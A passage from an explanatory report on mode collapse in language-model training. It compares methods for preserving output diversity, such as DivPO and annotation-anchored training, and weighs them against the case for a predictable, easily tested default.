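| Inverse probability scaling | The reward for common answers | Puzzles, molecules | Valid solutions found: 16% to 44% on one puzzle type | None apparent | 4 billion |
| Distribution matching | An added term in the loss | Optimization, mathematics | Inferred from better solutions | None; solutions improved | 7 billion |
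| Annotation-anchored training | Base training and SFT | Stories, chat requests | Loss of story variety cut 6.5-fold | About 0.1 points on standard tests | 2.5 billion |

DivPO is the best-supported option for a developer who wants more varied writing from an existing model, since it needs no new ratings and the researchers tested it on open-ended tasks. Annotation-anchored training preserved variety in content better, but it requires training a new base model. The puzzle results show that changing the objective can prevent collapse when a program can count the distinct answers, which is the easiest case.

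There appears to be no public evidence that a frontier developer has used any of these methods in a released assistant. Researchers at Meta worked on Community Alignment and DivPO, and researchers at Apple worked on annotation-anchored training, so large companies know about the problem. But a company's research papers don't show what goes into its products, and most companies publish little about their training. Olmo 3's training recipe is public, and as Karouzos and colleagues describe it, it uses none of these methods. Its final reinforcement learning stage doesn't even include a KL penalty.

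### The case for a predictable default

Developers may have good reasons to leave the default narrow. A user who asks for one story cares more about whether it is good than about how it compares with the stories other people received. The AI judge in the Olmo 3 study nearly always preferred the finished models' stories to the base model's far more varied ones. A user who asks the same medical or tax question twice and gets two different answers has reason to trust neither. Programs that pass an assistant's output to other software also depend on a stable format.

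Narrow behaviour is also easier to test. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts, a developer who samples 100 answers to that prompt will miss it about 90% of the time. Methods that raise the share of rare answers could also raise the share of rare bad ones, unless the reward reliably marks them as bad. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* acknowledges that greater diversity can preserve undesirable answers for this reason.

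Slocum and colleagues also argue that amplification can reduce the effect of raters' mistakes. In the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time. Some of this disagreement reflects taste, but some is surely error. Suppose one answer is better and 30% of raters pick the other because they are in a hurry. A model that matched the raters' proportions would give the worse answer 30% of the time, while a model with standard training would almost never give it. Amplification then works like a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single voter.

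Variety is therefore worth preserving when raters disagree mostly because of taste, as with a coffee joke, but not when they disagree mostly because of error, as with a drug dose. Karouzos and colleagues, citing Jain and colleagues (2025), say current methods can't yet preserve variety selectively. A developer could apply DivPO only to creative prompts, but the published experiments don't show whether the variety would spread to factual answers.

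These arguments support a predictable default more than they support a model that can produce nothing else. A developer can keep the usual coffee joke as the default and still train the model to produce an unusual one on request. Companies can also choose different defaults, since an assistant that is always dry and terse is as predictable as one that is always cheerful.
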